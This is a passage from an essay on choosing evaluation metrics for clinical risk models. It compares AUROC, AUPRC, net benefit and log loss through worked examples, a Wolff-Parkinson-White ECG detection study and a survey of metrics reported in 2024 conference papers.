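McDermott and colleagues recommend AUROC when developers compare models with no particular use in mind, when missed cases are very harmful, and when scarce resources must be shared between patient groups. They reserve AUPRC for uses where false positives do more harm than missed cases and fairness isn't a concern. They add that researchers can report both metrics, and that their advice is about which one should guide model selection.

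They argue that clinicians will set a low threshold if missing a case is very harmful. Correcting ranking mistakes among the patients with the highest predicted risk then makes no difference, because the model flags all of them anyway. AUPRC rewards these corrections most, so they prefer AUROC here.

Models A and B show that the argument depends on how bad a missed case is compared with a false positive. Model B has the higher AUROC, but it is the right choice only if a missed case is more than 38 times as bad as a false positive. At NICE's 3% threshold for suspected cancer, a missed case counts as about 32 times as bad, which most people would call very serious. But model A is better at that threshold, so a developer who followed the advice would choose the wrong model.

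The flaw is that a threshold can be low in absolute terms but high for the population. A threshold of 3% is three times the hospital's prevalence, so it should pick out a fairly small group at raised risk, and how the models rank the highest-risk patients matters. If 10% of patients had the event and the models kept their sensitivities and false positive rates, model B would be better at thresholds up to about 22%, where a missed case is only 3.5 times as bad as a false positive. McDermott and colleagues say their advice on missed cases applies "regardless of any class imbalance", but prevalence strongly affects how much worse than a false positive a missed case must be for model B to be the better choice.

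Their argument implies that corrections lower in the list should get more credit, but AUROC also doesn't do this, because it gives every correction the same credit. This makes it better suited than AUPRC to very low thresholds, but net benefit at the threshold would be better than either.

They use AUROC when the model's use isn't fixed because it gives every correction equal credit. They argue that without known costs, there is no reason to value one correction over another. Flores and colleagues would use log loss or the Brier score in that situation, unless patients compete for places. Both choices imply a view about thresholds, but Hand also objects that AUROC's weights differ from model to model.

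### The advice to avoid AUPRC

*Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* recommends four essential items for reports on a clinical model: AUROC, a calibration plot, a measure of clinical utility such as net benefit with a decision curve, and a plot of the predicted risks in patients with and without the event. The recommendation is based on two criteria. A measure should be proper, and it should either describe only statistical performance or correctly account for the harms of errors. Of the 32 measures assessed, 17 met both criteria.

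AUPRC fails the second test. Van Calster and colleagues argue that it mixes discrimination with usefulness, because it ignores true negatives without specifying how much a false positive matters. They add that it has no clear interpretation and depends on prevalence.

AUPRC's weights come from the ranking and the prevalence, whereas net benefit's come from a judgement about harm that clinicians can dispute. This is a stronger criticism of AUPRC than its omission of true negatives, which isn't persuasive by itself. In a dataset of known size and prevalence, precision and recall determine the number of true negatives. The formula for net benefit has no term for true negatives either, and Van Calster and colleagues explain that net benefit accounts for them by comparing the harm of a false positive with the outcome of a true negative.

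The four recommended items wouldn't show that either model A or model B is better overall. Model B has the higher AUROC, both calibration plots are perfect, and the decision curves cross. The curves cross because model A's high-risk group contains fewer of the events than model B's but has a much higher risk, which the plot of predicted risks would show. Someone with a specific decision to make could use these plots to choose a model, but a developer who has to pick one of 50 candidates automatically still needs a single number. The guidance is mainly about reporting on a model, although it notes that strictly proper measures are useful for comparing models on the same data.

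### A screening test, a ward alarm and a risk shown to a patient

Suppose the hospital wants to screen its 10,000 patients, and clinicians would offer a follow-up scan above a risk threshold somewhere between 1% and 2%. Each patient's decision is separate and the threshold is roughly known, so net benefit over that range is the right measure. Model B is the better choice by that measure. Using it would lead to 1,910 unnecessary scans and 10 missed events, compared with 10 unnecessary scans and 60 missed events for model A.

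The developer should also check how much the result depends on prevalence, which may be lower among people invited for screening than in the data used to test the models. Cabitza and colleagues recommend reporting net benefit for several credible prevalences. If 0.5% of people had the event and the developer recalibrated both models, the decision curves would cross at a threshold of 1.3% instead of 2.6%. Model A would then be better at the 1.51% threshold used in lung screening.

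The choice is different for a ward alarm if staff can respond to only a limited number of patients. If they have time for only 50, model A would find 40 events and model B would find two, so the hospital should choose model A even if a missed case is hundreds of times as bad as a wasted visit.

The number of places doesn't matter when there are more places than patients worth seeing. With time for 400 patients, staff using model A would spend the last 350 visits on people with a 0.6% risk and find about two more events. If they wouldn't visit someone at that risk, they need a risk threshold to decide whom to visit. Alarms also need a threshold, because they sound one at a time and staff can't rank all the patients first. The hospital has to set one in advance that produces about the right number of alarms, then check the actual number, the share that are genuine and the number of missed cases.

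When a patient sees the predicted risk, the developer doesn't know what decision the patient will make with it or what threshold they will apply. AUROC and AUPRC are unsuitable because they don't measure whether the probabilities are correct. The developer should check the calibration plot, particularly among the low risks that most patients will see, and compare models by log-likelihood. Model A has the better log-likelihood because it identifies 50 people with an 80% risk. But model B is more informative for patients who would act at a risk of 1% or 2%, so the restricted log loss is a better guide if most patients are likely to be deciding about a simple test.

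### A heart condition at 471 to 1

*Wolff-Parkinson-White Detection at 471:1 Class Imbalance* (Altman, 2026) is a recent example of choosing models by average precision. People with Wolff-Parkinson-White syndrome are born with an extra electrical pathway in the heart, which can cause dangerous rhythms and occasionally sudden death. Doctors often miss the pattern it produces on an electrocardiogram (ECG). The study pooled 66,951 ECGs from two public collections, and 142 of the recordings (0.21%) had the pattern.

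Altman gives two reasons for using average precision as the primary metric. It is more demanding than AUROC when events are rare, and it is sensitive to the top of the list, "where a screening tool operates". The first reason is weak, because a metric that gives lower values doesn't necessarily choose better models. The second is sound only if the tool will flag very few recordings, and the study's results show how much the number flagged can vary.

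| Recordings flagged per 1,000 | Cases found | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 43.5% | 90.9% |
| 2.0 | 69.6% | 75.5% |
| 5.8 | 80.9% | 30.0% |
| 99.9 | 93.0% | 2.0% |

Average precision suits a user who will review two recordings per thousand, but it barely reflects how well the model finds the last cases, which matter to a user willing to review a hundred. Moving from two recordings per thousand to about six adds roughly 15 false positives for each extra case found, and moving from six to a hundred adds about 360. Altman leaves this choice to the user, who could compare those numbers with the cost of having a cardiologist read an ECG.

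Altman chose a combination of two detectors over the best single detector, mainly because the combination raised fewer false alarms. Their average precision was almost identical, at 0.717 for the combination and 0.718 for the single detector.

| Results on the 115 cases used for development | Cases found | False positives |
|---|---|---|
| Best single detector | 87 | 37 |
| Combination of two detectors | 80 | 25 |

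The combination avoids 12 false positives but misses seven more cases. At these settings its net benefit is higher only for thresholds above about 37%, where a missed case is considered less than 1.7 times as bad as a false alarm. That weighting is hard to defend for a tool whose false alarms lead to a second look at an ECG. On the held-out test data, which had only 14 cases, both found eight, with 10 false positives for the single detector and three for the combination. The combination's average precision on those data was 0.595 (confidence interval 0.35 to 0.85). Altman acknowledges that readers who care more about sensitivity should prefer the single detector, and reports both. The second reason for the combination was that it might work better on recordings from a new hospital.

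The tool reports a percentile rank instead of a probability. Altman argues that users might dismiss a small percentage even when it warrants a review, and that a probability calibrated at one hospital may be wrong at another. The second point is well supported, because one detector's raw scores were 2.7 times as high in one collection as in the other at the same percentile. But a rank can make a risk seem too high. A patient in the top 10% might assume that the condition is likely when only 2% of that group have it. That share also changes with prevalence, so each hospital would still have to measure how many of its own patients at a given rank have the condition.

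### What researchers report

The language-model survey by Flores and colleagues covered 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences: ICML (general machine learning), FAccT (fairness and accountability) and CHIL (machine learning in health).

| Share of papers on binary classifiers | ICML | FAccT | CHIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 55.8% | 61.3% | 33.6% |
| AUPRC | 8.7% | 2.9% | 27.7% |

AUROC appeared in 78.8% of the CHIL papers. Proper scores were rare overall and appeared in fewer than 5% of the ICML papers. Health researchers relied on accuracy less than other researchers did, but they mostly replaced it with AUROC, which can't detect wrong probabilities.

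Flores and colleagues conclude that researchers' metrics don't match the decisions their models support. They believe these are mostly separate decisions with uncertain thresholds. Their counts of accuracy, AUROC and AUPRC are probably about right, since the team found them accurate in the handful of papers it checked by hand. The evidence about the decisions is weaker. A second language model judged that most papers involved separate decisions, but the team left this out of its summary because the judgement required more complex reasoning. The survey covers conference papers, so it doesn't show what medical journals publish or what hospitals check before they use a model.
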